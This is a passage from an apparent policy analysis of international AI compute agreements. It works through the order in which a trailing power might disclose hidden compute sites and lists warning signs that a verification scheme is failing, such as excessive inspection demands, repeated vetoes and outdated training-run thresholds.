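Suppose a trailing power has 100 units of compute. Its rival has found sites with 70 units, and the other 30 are in six hidden sites of five units each. As in the earlier example, the rival thinks an attack is worthwhile if it can destroy at least 80 percent of the compute. The table compares two orders of disclosure.

| Step | Addresses first | Share the rival can destroy | Addresses last | Share the rival can destroy |
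|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The state lists every address | 100% | Both states seal full lists, and the weaker one declares its total | 70% |
| 2 | It declares its total | 100% | Inspectors check the sites the rival already knows | 70% |
| 3 | Inspectors check every site | 100% | The rival opens part of its own list and promises not to attack | 70% |
| 4 | The rival opens part of its own list | 100% | The state opens one hidden site, chosen at random | 75% |
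| 5 | The rival promises not to attack | 100% | The state opens the other five | 100% |

If the talks have a 10 percent chance of collapsing after each of the first four steps, a state that gives its addresses first has a 34 percent chance of being left exposed to a worthwhile attack. Giving the addresses last removes that risk, because the rival can never destroy more than 75 percent of the state's compute before the final step. Inspectors will still have checked 75 percent of the compute by then.

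The state has little margin at step 4. Opening two hidden sites instead of one would raise the rival's share to 80 percent, where the chance of a collapse is about 7 percent. The state also does not know exactly what its rival has found. If the rival had secretly discovered one of the six hidden sites, opening one at random would bring the rival's share to 80 percent five times out of six. A careful state would therefore assume that its rival knows more than it appears to. A state whose total is below the earlier dividing line of 87.5 units should also keep that total sealed.

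After step 5 the rival has every address, so the order no longer matters. If the agreement then had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a collapse within ten years would be 40 percent. The state could instead stop at step 4 and open one hidden site a year, moving the chips from each opened site to a new place and resealing the list before opening another. Its exposure would stay at 75 percent or less, but the rival would get less certainty. If one of the six entries were false, the rival would have about a 42 percent chance of finding it within three years.

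A rival might reject this as too little, and a state determined to cheat would certainly propose it. The stronger side can make slow disclosure more acceptable to itself by making its own concessions slowly. Philippe and colleagues describe a similar exchange with North Korea as "action for action", in which each side makes a small concession and then waits for the other to do the same. Concessions to a trailing AI power might include access to chips, limits on the leader's training runs and inspections of the leader's data centers.

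### Signs that a design is failing

Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying limits the records a state shares, and the remaining doubt leads to demands for more. An adviser can track both the monitor's requests and the number of unresolved questions. If the monitor keeps asking for new kinds of records while that number stays the same, the extra access is not adding assurance. The inspected state should then offer a joint test of the method before it hands over more data.

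The subject of inspectors' questions matters as much as the number. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement have reason to ask about chip counts and training records. Questions about guards, government communications or the movements of officials are more useful for planning an attack, as the record in Iraq suggests. Repeated challenges at places where no large cluster could plausibly be are another bad sign.

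Repeated refusals are a warning sign. Acton and colleagues would let a host state veto the inspection of a particular warhead store, but they expect an agreement to collapse if either side uses the veto too often. Other warning signs are a state repeatedly finding reasons to suspend inspections, delaying its new sealed list, or being unable to open an entry when the inspectors choose it. Any of these may have an innocent cause, so the agreement should say in advance how many are tolerable.

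Domestic opponents can also raise the standard of verification until nothing meets it. During the nuclear test ban debates, some people pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was physically possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The AI equivalent might be a secret training run spread over hundreds of tiny sites. Daley wants new demands for access to rest on tested evidence. A government that raises such a scenario should be able to say how large the run would be and how likely current checks are to miss it.

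A scheme may also work as designed but detect a forbidden training run too late to warn the rival, after the developer has finished and copied the model. The limit can also become outdated, because developers can improve a model without a new training run by giving it more computing power while it answers questions. If models keep improving while every declared run stays under the threshold, the parties need to change what they count.

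Catching a violation does not mean an agreement has failed. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union broke both SALT II and the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, yet the two sides later signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then START. They recommend proportionate responses that keep the agreement alive. Daley suggests extra inspections first and then the loss of market access. These steps matter a great deal to a trailing power, because without them its rival could respond to a violation or a false alarm only by doing nothing or by using the list to attack.
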